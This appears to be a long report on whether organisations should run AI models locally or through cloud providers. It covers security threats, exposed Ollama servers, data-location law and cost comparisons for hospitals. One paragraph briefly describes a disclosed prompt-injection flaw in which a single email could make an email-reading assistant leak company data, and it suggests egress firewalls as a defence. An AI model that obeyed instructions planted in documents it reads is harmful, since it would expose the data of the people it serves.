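Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand someone with physical access to the machine, and neither plans a fix. How much this matters depends on who has that access. A hyperscaler's data centre has guards and cameras, and few of its employees could attach such a device unnoticed. Confidential computing offers less protection on a peer-to-peer marketplace, where the machine's owner has physical access and might be exactly the person the customer needs protection from.

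### Why not compute on encrypted data?

With fully homomorphic encryption, a server could run a model on a prompt without decrypting it, so the customer would not have to trust the cloud company or the chip maker. The mathematics works, but encrypted numbers are far larger than the originals, and every calculation adds noise that the server must periodically reduce with further, slow calculations. Steps that are simple on ordinary numbers, such as picking the larger of two, need long approximations on encrypted ones.

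*Cachemir* (2026), one of the faster systems for running models on encrypted data, needs just under 100 seconds on a GPU to produce one token with Llama 3 8B. Without encryption, a B200 can read the whole model in 2 milliseconds, so encryption makes each token tens of thousands of times slower. A 300-token answer would take about eight hours. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B.

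Anderson and colleagues also considered splitting each request among several companies so that none of them sees the whole text. They judged this infeasible for AI models too, and expect that customers will have to trust the maker of the hardware "for the time being and the foreseeable future".

### The same test for local deployment

Running a model locally removes the risk that a provider will log, read or train on prompts, but replaces it with the risk of the organisation's own mistakes. The best evidence comes from Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but many owners open it to other machines without requiring a password.

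| Count of exposed Ollama servers | Who counted | When published or counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,139 | Cisco Talos | September 2025 |
| About 10,600 | Censys, without probable decoys | September 2025 |
| 175,000 | SentinelOne and Censys | January 2026 |
| Over 25,000 | The newsletter insecurestack | April 2026 |
| Over 300,000 | Cyera | May 2026 |

The figures differ so much partly because the counting methods differ. SentinelOne and Censys added up every address they saw over several months, while a single search shows only the servers in its index at that moment. Some apparent servers are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* left out machines that offered an implausible number of services at once, including many on Amazon's cloud.

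The count grew from 1,139 to 25,000 for the same query on the same search engine. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack attributes part of the growth, but not all of it, to better indexing. About 30% of the servers were in the European Union. None of these counts shows how many servers belong to businesses, and many are probably hobbyists' machines.

**Missing updates.** Malware Patrol, which sells security data, checked 4,400 exposed Ollama servers and found only about 7% running the latest version (*Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible*). Old versions can be dangerous even if the model is harmless. In May 2026, ThaiCERT warned of a flaw that lets an attacker read parts of a server's memory without logging in (*Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances*). A provider can fix such a flaw for all its customers at once, whereas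 each owner has to install the update.

**Weaker security staff.** A large provider can pay people to watch for intruders at all hours. The reference server's budget covers a quarter of one engineer's time, and that engineer also has to keep the model running. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* notes that self-hosted servers lack the central monitoring and access controls of commercial services. The owner of a local model also gets no provider warning when someone uses a stolen password, one of the things Anthropic's new monitoring looks for.

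**Insiders.** Google designed its private cloud so that no single administrator can read user data, but in a small organisation one administrator can often read the data and delete the evidence. Running a model locally may also put the data within reach of people with a reason to look, such as colleagues curious about a salary or a neighbour's illness. An owner can reduce this risk by storing as few prompts as possible and by logging every access on a system that the administrator doesn't control.

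A model with tools to search the web, send email or run code can send data out by itself, unlike one that can only produce text. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the exposed servers SentinelOne and Censys found could call tools. Anyone who reaches such a server may be able to use whatever it is connected to.

A closed network does not fully solve this, because the attack can arrive in a document that the agent reads. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a single email make the assistant leak company data, without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it. Copilot is a cloud service, but a local agent that reads email and can reach the internet has the same weakness. Google's private cloud blocks all outgoing data unless a rule allows it, and an owner can set up a firewall to do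 the same for an agent.

### When local deployment is safer

| Threat | Safer choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs, staff or training | Local | No provider receives the text |
| Lawsuit against the provider | Local | A court can still order the organisation to produce its own logs |
| Eavesdropping on traffic patterns | Local, if users are on the same site | The traffic never crosses the internet |
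| Outside attackers | Local if the server is closed off and up to date; otherwise a large provider | Most owners have fewer security staff |
| A dishonest administrator | Confidential computing in a large cloud | Administrators cannot read the protected memory |
| Physical tampering or theft | A large data centre | An office server room is easier to enter |
| An agent tricked into sending data | Neither | The risk depends on the agent's tools and permissions |

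A hospital with its own security team and a closed network will probably reduce its risk by running the model itself, especially if it mainly fears the provider's archive or a foreign government's legal power over the provider. A ten-person law firm with no technical staff is probably safer with a large provider under zero data retention, as long as it uses only the services that the zero-retention promise covers. If the firm cannot accept a provider reading the text at all, it can avoid both the provider and an exposed server by running a small model on a laptop without outside tools. The laptop still needs an encrypted disk in case someone steals it.

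## When does the law require data to stay local?

Hardly any law requires an organisation to own the hardware that runs its AI models. Most privacy laws let an organisation send personal data to a model provider if it has the right contract and adequate security. Patient records, bank data and legal files all fall under such rules. Some laws also require data to stay in a particular country or region, but a cloud company's data centre there is normally enough. Only classified information and some defence and export-controlled data are barred from ordinary cloud services.

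### Four different demands

People who say data "must stay local" may mean any of four things. Security means keeping unauthorised people out, wherever the data is. Data residency means storing and processing data in a given country or region. Data sovereignty means that only a chosen country's laws apply to the data, wherever the provider is based. A ban on outside processing excludes every outside company, even a secure domestic one.

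The table shows which of these an organisation in the EU can achieve with each way of running a model.

| Way of running the model | Security | EU residency | EU sovereignty | Ban on outside processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US provider's API, standard service | Depends on the provider | No | No | No |
| US provider's API, EU region | Depends on the provider | Yes, if the contract also covers logs and support | No | No |
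| GPUs rented from a US cloud company in the EU | Depends on the provider and the customer | Yes | No | No |
| GPUs rented from a European-owned cloud company | Depends on the provider and the customer | Yes | Usually | No |
| Owned server in the EU | Depends on the owner | Yes | Yes, unless foreign courts have power over the owner | Yes |

Residency is the easiest of the four to buy and to overrate. In May 2025, Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely. The regulator treated that access as a transfer to China, although TikTok had said it kept the data on servers elsewhere.

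### What the GDPR allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf is a "processor". Article 28 lets the customer use any processor that offers sufficient guarantees. The contract between them must limit the processor to the customer's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, and require it to delete or return the data when the service ends. The processor also needs the customer's permission to use subcontractors. A provider that trained its own models on the customer's prompts without permission would break these terms.

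Health data needs an additional legal justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as medical treatment, but the regulation doesn't specify where the data has to be stored.

Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) requires a further legal basis. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects data to an "essentially equivalent" standard, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. Without one, most companies use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved.

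The adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and more than 3,700 had joined by November 2026. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, because US surveillance did not meet EU standards, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

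The current framework dates from 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it and lost in September 2025. The court held that US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval if a court can review the collection afterwards, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. In the United States, the Data Protection Review Court does this review. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025 (case C-703/25 P; EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025), and the case was still pending in November 2026.

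A second threat to the framework came on June 29, 2026, when the US Supreme Court, in Trump v. Slaughter, upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, the campaign group of Max Schrems, whose cases brought down both earlier arrangements, counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision. It adds that the Data Protection Review Court is part of the US Justice Department and owes its independence to an executive order that a president can change at any time.

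noyb concludes that the framework has collapsed. Legally it has not, because the adequacy decision remains valid until the Court of Justice annuls it or the Commission withdraws it. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that a Commission official, Louisa Klingvall, said the Slaughter ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. The EU's privacy regulators have nevertheless asked the Commission to review the framework, and Schrems said in August that he was preparing a new challenge.

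Klingvall also said that the ruling leaves the GDPR's other transfer tools intact. Those tools would help if the framework fell because of the FTC, but less if the Court of Justice objected to US surveillance again, because companies that use standard clauses must check whether the recipient country's law undermines them. After the 2020 judgment, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, said it could find no effective technical safeguard where a cloud company has to read the data and its government's powers to access that data go too far. Language models have to process readable text, so this warning applies directly to APIs run from the United States.

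An organisation that wants to be safe from such a judgment could, without owning a server, choose a model that runs in the EU with no access from outside.

### Health records and banks

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets hospitals, doctors and insurers use outside companies that sign a "business associate" contract. The contract limits what the company may do with patient data and requires it to protect the data, report breaches and impose the same terms on subcontractors. A cloud company must sign one even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle a case that involved storing over 3,000 patients' data with a cloud company that had not signed such a contract.

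HIPAA does not require patient data to stay in the United States, but some states have stricter rules. Florida requires health care providers that use certified electronic records to keep patient information in the United States or Canada.

Some EU countries add residency rules. France requires companies that host patient records for others to hold a certificate, and the current version of that certificate requires storage in the European Economic Area. German law lets hospitals and health insurers process patient data in the cloud only in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or a country with an adequacy decision. If the EU-US framework ended, a German hospital could therefore not keep using a cloud service in the United States by switching to standard contractual clauses.

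The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025, does not require data to stay in the EU, as its preamble explicitly states. Firms' contracts with technology suppliers must name the countries where the supplier will store and process data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also allow inspections and audits, and the firm needs a plan for leaving the supplier. Suppliers from outside the EU that regulators classify as critical must set up an EU subsidiary, but they can still provide the service from elsewhere.

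These rules affect the choice of provider more than the choice between cloud and owned hardware. A large cloud company can offer a bank audit rights, but a marketplace that rents out strangers' GPUs could hardly do so. Open-weight models make the exit plan easier because the bank can move the same model to another host.

### The US ban on sending bulk data to certain countries

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data by people and companies linked to "countries of concern", which include China, Russia and Iran. A collection counts as large if, over twelve months, it covers more than 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, or 10,000 for health or financial records.

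The rule bans selling such data to those countries. It also bans most deals that give them access to bulk genetic data. Contracts with suppliers, including cloud companies, are legal only if security measures keep the supplier from reading identifiable data. A model host has to read its customers' prompts, so a US clinic that sent 12,000 patients' records to a Chinese company's API would probably break the rule.

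The Justice Department's rule covers patient data even after it has been properly de-identified, when HIPAA no longer applies. The rule would also apply to a data centre in Singapore if a Chinese company owned the operator. But the clinic can download a Chinese model and run it on American servers, since that gives the Chinese developer no access to the records.

### Lawyers' and doctors' secrets

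In Germany, lawyers and doctors who reveal a client's or patient's secrets can go to prison. Since 2017 the criminal code has allowed them to share secrets that a service provider needs for its work, provided they bind the provider to secrecy. Lawyers can normally use a service abroad only if secrets there have protection comparable to Germany's. They also need the client's consent to use an outside service for a single case, though not for general office software.

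The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI similarly says that lawyers must make reasonable efforts to protect client information, which can include checking a provider's terms. They need the client's informed consent before entering such information into a tool that learns from it, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. A business API that does not train on prompts avoids that problem, but an employee's personal account may not.

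### Defence and export-controlled data

US law treats showing controlled technical data to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, a manufacturer may need a licence before a foreign engineer can open a missile drawing. Storing the data in most other countries doesn't count as an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient and no third party has the key. This exemption works for backups but not for a standard API, because the provider's system has to decrypt the drawing.

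The manufacturer can use a cloud service that gives access only to US citizens, permanent residents and others whom the law treats as "US persons". It can also run a model itself, but must keep its foreign employees away from the data unless it has a licence for them.

Defence contractors that store sensitive but unclassified military information in an outside cloud must use a service that meets the government's FedRAMP Moderate security standard or an equivalent. A cloud company working directly for the Defense Department must normally keep the department's data in the United States, but this rule did not fully control access to the data. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft's engineers in China were helping to maintain the department's cloud systems, with American "digital escorts" entering their commands. Within days, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's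 cloud work.

Classified information may go only on systems that a government has approved for it. This rule comes closest to a complete ban on outside processing, but governments can approve systems run by private companies. Amazon and Microsoft both run separate clouds, cut off from the public internet, for classified US information.

### China's localisation rules

China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and large banks, to store personal and "important" data from their Chinese operations in China. They must pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Other companies also need an assessment to export important data, personal data about more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal data about 10,000 or more. Below those levels, they can export personal data under a standard contract or certification,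 and small exports of ordinary personal data are exempt.

Chinese law also prohibits handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A multinational company will often find it simplest to run an open-weight model on rented cloud machines in China for its Chinese business and use another system elsewhere.

### How the CLOUD Act reaches data abroad

In 2013 US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and won on appeal in 2016. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States.

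Prosecutors normally need a warrant to get the content of a customer's files, which a judge issues on probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. They serve the warrant on the provider, which retrieves the files from whichever data centre holds them. If the customer is a foreigner living abroad, the provider has a special right to object, but only when complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have signed such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019.

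Without an agreement, a US court order can require a provider to hand over data that EU law protects. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is not in itself a sufficient reason to hand over personal data from the EU. The provider can ask the US court to consider the conflict, but the court can still enforce the order.

Whether a foreign government can demand data depends mainly on who controls it. A European subsidiary of a US company offers little protection from US orders if the parent can obtain its files, and a European company with business in the United States may also face such orders. Other countries claim similar powers. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVHcloud to give data stored in France and other countries to Canadian police.

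In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data that the French state's purchasing body entrusts to the company. He said he could not guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass this data to US authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened and that Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded. His answer shows that the legal risk is real, but not that US authorities often use their power to demand such data.

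heise's *Digital liberation* reports that Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, argues that Europe's security is not guaranteed while US providers hold its data. A company worried about competitors or criminals has less reason to care about this risk than a ministry worried about the US government.

The amount of text the provider stores also matters. A warrant for stored data yields little from an API with zero retention, and a provider cannot hand over readable text it never had. Confidential computing could therefore reduce the risk more than moving the data centre would.

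### Customer-held keys and European operating companies

US cloud companies have responded by letting customers keep the encryption keys to stored files, so the provider can hand over only encrypted data. This does not protect text that a model is processing.

US cloud providers have also set up separate European operations. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. German companies run it, and its staff live in the EU. This arrangement improves data residency and makes the service less dependent on US systems. But Amazon still owns it, so a US court might decide that Amazon controls the data.

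Licensing cloud software to a local company separates ownership more clearly. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which does the same with Microsoft's. Google and Microsoft supply the technology and updates, and the French companies run the servers.

France tests such arrangements with SecNumCloud, a certificate from its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The provider must meet hundreds of security requirements, have its headquarters in the EU, and store and process customers' data there. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% individually and 39% together. S3NS received the certificate in December 2025, which shows that a European-owned service can qualify while using American software.

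The certificate applies to individual services, so a buyer should check that it covers the GPUs or the model and not just ordinary storage. Germany's C5 scheme, in contrast, focuses on security and does not restrict foreign ownership, so a C5 report is poor evidence of sovereignty.

### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed EU-wide sovereignty rules on June 3, 2026, but they are not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress on November 18.

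The proposal would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria:

- At level 1, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its infrastructure and customers' data there, unless a public customer chooses otherwise. It assesses itself. A US company's European subsidiary could qualify.
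- At level 2, an independent auditor checks the service, and staff must also be in the EU. A foreign-owned provider must prove that it has prevented foreign governments from reading customers' data or disrupting the service.
- At level 3, staff must be EU citizens and foreign companies may not control the provider, unless the Commission makes an exception for their country.
- Level 4 is the highest, and a provider must meet the conditions of all the lower levels to reach it.

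Carniaux's testimony makes it hard to see how an ordinary US-owned service could reach level 2 by contract alone. The service would need technical measures that prevent its American parent from reading the data. Customer-held keys would not be enough for a service that runs a model.

The levels cover software but not hardware, so a European cloud company could use NVIDIA's chips at any level. Level 1 also excludes foreign-owned providers whose home country requires them to report security flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This probably excludes Chinese companies, because China has had such a rule since 2021.

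The rules would mainly bind public bodies that buy cloud services. All of these bodies would need at least level 1, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. Those that help preserve public order, such as bodies working in defence, policing or essential services, would need level 2, 3 or 4. They could make exceptions if no suitable service existed, if a recent tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost was disproportionate.

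Governments would have a year after the law took effect to assess their services, and up to another year to move those that did not meet its requirements. Even if the law took effect in 2027, some public bodies could stay with their present provider until 2029. These purchasing rules would not apply to a public body that ran a model on its own server, because it would not be buying a cloud service.

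Private companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health could carry out the same assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later make assessments and protective measures compulsory for them (Inside Global Tech, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth*, 2026). Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that Connect Europe, which represents large telecoms companies, opposes hastily extending compulsory rules to private operators. But Connect Europe (2026) welcomes using public demand to support European cloud companies. Its members would benefit from that demand because they sell cloud services, while compulsory rules would raise their costs as buyers.

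*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of a trade association for large technology companies that the proposal is discriminatory. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), a critique written with Zuzanna Warso, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the proposal will probably preserve the status quo. Both have a point, because foreign ownership is a serious obstacle from level 3 upwards, but level 1 would leave most large US companies in the market. The number of public bodies that end up at each level will matter more than the criteria themselves.

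The European Parliament may still change the proposal. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on November 11 that members wanted the proposal to give Europe more control over essential technologies. The EU-US data framework could also affect the outcome, because before exempting a country at level 3, the Commission would have to consider whether the country has an adequacy decision and whether that decision covers the whole country or only certain companies. The US decision covers only certain companies.

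### What the law leaves open

The table covers the main rules in late 2026. An owned server is lawful for every type of data listed, but classified data needs a government-approved system, and export-controlled data needs limits on which staff can see it. Customer contracts can be stricter than the law.

| Data | Options in the EU | Options in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer or staff data | Any cloud or API with a processor contract; a transfer basis as well if data leaves the European Economic Area | Any cloud or API, subject to state privacy laws |
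| Patient records | As above, but some countries add residency rules or certificates | Any cloud or API with a HIPAA contract; some states restrict the location |
| Data for a bank's critical functions | Any provider that accepts audits, discloses locations and supports a leaving plan | Any provider the bank can supervise as its regulators expect |
| Bulk sensitive data about Americans | No equivalent rule; the GDPR applies where it covers the data | Any provider not linked to a country of concern |
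| Clients' legal secrets | A provider bound to secrecy; national rules may restrict services abroad | A provider with reasonable safeguards; client consent if the tool learns from the data |
| Export-controlled technical data | Usually any secure provider within the EU; an export authorisation for access from outside | A cloud restricted to US persons, or a licence |
| Unclassified defence data | Depends on national rules and the contract | A cloud that meets FedRAMP Moderate or an equivalent; sometimes only in the US |
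| Classified data | Government-approved systems only | Government-approved systems only, including special clouds |

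## How much is it worth paying to keep data in-house?

The privacy premium is the price of keeping data in-house, measured as the yearly cost of local deployment minus that of the cheapest alternative that is lawful and secure enough. For a hospital group that processes 10 billion tokens a month, the premium is about $250,000 at early 2026 token prices and about $345,000 after later cuts. To justify the premium on security grounds alone, local deployment would have to lower the yearly chance of a serious breach by four or five percentage points, which is probably more than it can do. If the group will not let any provider read its text, the alternative becomes so much more expensive that the premium is negative.

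### The premium for a hospital group

Few hospitals publish how many tokens they use, but *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Duke's assistant, Scout, uses OpenAI's models to answer clinicians' questions about a patient's record. In the four weeks from its system-wide launch in July 2026, it processed a median of 9.2 billion tokens a week, at an estimated weekly API cost of $10,400, or about $1.135 per million tokens. A typical task takes roughly 400,000 to 600,000 tokens because Scout reads long records.

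Suppose a hospital group has a quarter of Duke's volume, or 10 billion tokens a month. The reference server costs $386,200 a year and can process 33.6 billion tokens a month with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Processing the group's volume would take about 50 hours a week at full load, so one server could just keep up with daytime demand. At Duke's rate, the cloud service would cost $136,200 a year, so the premium for keeping data in-house would be $250,000 a year.

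A US children's hospital already sends patient data to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud under a HIPAA contract, and Microsoft does not keep the conversations, according to *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*.

Yeh and colleagues used prices from late 2025 and early 2026 and say the models have since become over 70% cheaper. The table shows the premium before and after a 70% price cut.

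| Tokens a month | Share of server's capacity | Premium at $1.135 per million | Premium at $0.34 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 15% | $318,100 | $365,800 |
| 10 billion | 30% | $250,000 | $345,300 |
| 20 billion | 60% | $113,800 | $304,500 |
| 30 billion | 89% | −$22,400 | $263,600 |

At the older price, owning a server is cheaper than using the API if the server is almost fully used, but at the newer price, owning costs more no matter how much it is used.

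API customers also save money when they use fewer tokens. Duke removed a shortcut that searched a patient's entire history because those searches cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for searches of the last 30 days. This helped lower the mean cost per task from $3.48 in February to $1.12 in early August.

The premium also depends on what the hospital considers secure enough. If it won't let any provider read its text, the alternative to owning is renting GPUs around the clock with confidential computing. At the November 2026 rent, owning costs about $119,000 a year less, even before counting the renter's staff costs.

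*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) compares the costs of local and API models at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer that also builds AI servers. One programmer used Claude Opus by API for 28 days, then GLM models on four of the company's own GPUs for another 28. Counting the programmer's time, local deployment cost 40.1% less than Claude if other teams shared the GPUs, but 43.8% more if the company reserved them for this work. Caching had cut Claude's price to $0.57 per million tokens, compared with $2.83 for the shared GPUs, but the Claude setup used 17 times as many tokens. The programmer's tasks differed between the two periods, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

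### How much safer local deployment would have to be

The premium pays for itself through security if

fall in the yearly chance of a breach × cost of a breach ≥ premium

The best-known estimate of what a breach costs comes from IBM's yearly study. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (2026) reports that the average for healthcare fell from $7.42 million in 2025 to $6.64 million in 2026. At the 2026 average, a premium of $250,000 breaks even if keeping data in-house lowers the chance of a breach by 3.8 percentage points, up from 3.4 at the 2025 average. The premium of $345,000, which reflects current token prices, requires a drop of 5.2 points. American breaches cost more, about $11.5 million on average across all industries, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026). At that cost, the two premiums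 require drops of 2.2 and 3.0 points.

These averages are rough. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the study covered 602 breaches in 17 industries. That is about 35 per industry, so a few expensive cases can move an industry's average, which may be why the healthcare figure fell by 10.5% while the figure for all industries rose by 12%. IBM sells security products, so it has an interest in high estimates. Since every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the results can't show how likely one is.

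A fall of 3.8 points would be hard to achieve. Even if the local server were perfectly safe, the cloud service would have to cause the hospital a serious breach about once every 27 years. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 such customers would cause an average of 38 serious breaches a year. No large provider is publicly known to have caused nearly that many.

The local server also adds risks. IBM's healthcare summary, *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026), attributes 41% of breaches to IT failures and human error. Both become more likely when a hospital has another system to run. Phishing was among the three most common ways attackers got in, and moving the model in-house does not prevent it. Most patient data is in the hospital's main record system, which attackers can reach wherever the AI runs.

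### What the calculation leaves out

**Projects that need local hardware.** If no outside service is lawful or acceptable, the hospital has no outside price to subtract and should compare the full $386,200 with the project's value. If 300 employees each saved half an hour a week for 46 weeks a year, and their time cost $60 an hour, the project would be worth $414,000.

Patients and clients may care where their data goes even if the risk is small. If using an API would lose a law firm a client worth $250,000 a year in profit, the firm has as good a reason to pay the premium for in-house hardware as one that expects a breach. But firms can ask their clients before buying a server, and many may find that a good contract is enough.

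**A weaker model.** If 1,000 clinicians each spent two extra minutes a week correcting a weaker model's answers, at $150 an hour, the lost time would cost about $240,000 a year, nearly as much as the $250,000 premium. This could easily happen, since the open-weight models tested in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* did worse than GPT-5.3 Chat on radiology reports. At Pegatron, 74.9% of the programmer's code changes with the local model were repairs, compared with 45.9% with Claude, though the programmer used different coding software with each model, which may explain some of the gap.

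Some costs of clinical AI don't appear on the vendor's bill. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that needed a ten-person team to introduce a commercial note-writing assistant to more than 2,400 clinicians. Clinicians would need much the same training and support with a local model, so this cost doesn't change the premium for keeping data in-house. Some hospitals also give vendors commercial rights to clinical data, so their cloud service costs more than the bill suggests and the true premium is smaller.

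### Keeping only sensitive requests local

In a hybrid setup, software on the organisation's own network sends sensitive requests to a local model and the rest to an API. This saves money only if it lets the organisation buy a smaller machine. It is a better fit for a bank that gets many general questions than for a hospital, where nearly every request may be sensitive. At Duke, 92.5% of Scout's tasks were for direct patient care.

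*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that classifies requests by their identifying details and context. It gives each name, place or other identifier a weight and adds up the weights. It also checks for words such as "I", because someone planning a trip to Tokyo reveals more than someone asking which country Tokyo is in. The system sends low-risk requests to the cloud and keeps high-risk ones local. For those in between, it randomly changes the sensitive details, a cloud model writes an outline from the altered request, and a local model completes the answer using the original. PRISM needed 40 to 50% of the time and energy of methods that protect every request alike, but the test requests were artificial.

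A trained classifier can also decide where to send each request. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) uses a small model that takes 7 milliseconds to judge how difficult a request is and whether it contains personal data. If the classifier is less than 80% confident, the request goes to the largest local model. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time. Costs fell by 33% when easy, medium and hard requests were equally common, and by 52% when most were easy.

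These savings came from using smaller models for easier requests, and would not have required local hardware. Dey ran all the models in a single region of Amazon's cloud. The accuracy figure may not hold for longer documents, because the classifier reads only the first 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. That was enough for the test questions, which averaged 14 to 33 tokens, but it would miss a patient's name further down a letter. Even at 99.2% accuracy, an organisation with 10,000 requests a day would mislabel about 80 of them, though some of those errors would concern only difficulty.

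Ordinary routing software is poorly suited to keeping sensitive data in-house, because it chooses a model by difficulty and price and ignores sensitivity (*Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, 2026). *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested a router that kept simple requests local. The router sent 5.6% of requests containing personal data to the cloud (28 of 500) and 25% of those containing secrets (76 of 300). The study also tested software that removes identifiers before a request is sent. It caught every email address and phone number but missed 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names.

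*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) explains that anyone who can see which model handled a request may learn that it was sensitive, even without reading it. An organisation should therefore protect its routing logs as well as its prompts.

For small jobs, the API savings may not cover even cheap hardware. A hybrid system in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) cut API costs by about half, but this saved only 11 cents per 1,000 queries. At that rate, a $500 graphics card would need to handle about 4.7 million queries to pay for itself, before electricity and maintenance.

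### Two hospitals that run their own models

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels bought a server with eight H200 GPUs for $400,000. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the hospital built an assistant into its record system using the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. No patient data leaves the hospital's network. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 users sent the assistant 20,225 messages, most often to find information or summarise records. Users rated fewer than 1% of its answers, 90 positively and 100 negatively. The study did not measure time saved or effects on patients.

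The server can handle about two requests a second, so if each message needed one request, it could have answered all five months' messages in under three hours. Spread over four years, the purchase price alone comes to about $2 per message, compared with a mean of 25 cents for a Scout task in September 2026. Only part of that cost is for the assistant, because the hospital also uses the server for clinical coding, training models and research. Griot and colleagues say that a hospital that only wants to run a model could use a smaller model on hardware costing under $50,000.

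University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany chose a cheaper setup, with a single H100 running Llama 3.2 90B. Two months after the system launched in March 2025, Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues surveyed its 322 registered users for *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026). Of the 91 who gave complete answers, 63% used it at least once a week and 44% said it saved them at least half an hour a week. But 37% criticised the quality of its answers, and some complained of invented references. The respondents had chosen to use the system and estimated their own time savings, so the average employee probably gained less.

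Saint-Luc's light use casts doubt on some calculations that favour owning. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized hospital that sends 648,000 requests a day and could replace $900,000 a year in API charges with a $150,000 server. Saint-Luc's staff sent their assistant about 127 messages a day. Automatic processing of records could add many more requests, but a hospital should count them before buying a server.

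### What surveys say about moving AI in-house

Wakefield Research surveyed 1,500 enterprise architects and other infrastructure specialists in nine markets, and 66% said their organisation had moved at least some AI work from public clouds to private clouds or its own premises. The share ranged from 43% in Singapore to 83% in South Africa among the countries listed in *SA companies are shunning public cloud for AI workloads* (Davison, 2026). The survey was commissioned by Cloudera, which sells software for managing data in private and public clouds.

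The research company Omdia surveyed business leaders in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region for Schneider Electric, which sells power and cooling equipment for data centres. It found that 55% were choosing to run at least part of their AI on their own premises, according to Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns*. Of these, 30% named privacy and security as a main reason, 22% reliability and 21% compliance.

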